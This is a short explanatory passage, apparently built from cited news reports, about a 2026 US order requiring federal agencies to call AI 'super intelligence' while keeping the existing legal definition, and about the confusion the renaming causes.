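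*The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) explains that the order telling US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) also reports that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. Agencies have no deadline for switching and don't have to revise old documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, which would then need to go through Congress.

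The existing definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. It includes chess engines, spam filters and systems that warn farmers about pests, all of which are now called "Super Intelligence" in official American usage. Most AI researchers use the term to mean nearly the opposite of a narrow tool like a spam filter, and Morris and colleagues found no system that qualified.

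Trump called the new term, "superintelligence", "much more accurate", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The term does fit some recent results in mathematics. But some agencies were still using "AI" in December, and a company reading a federal notice about superintelligence now has to check the legal definition to learn whether the notice concerns a hypothetical machine that surpasses humanity or ordinary software such as an email sorter.
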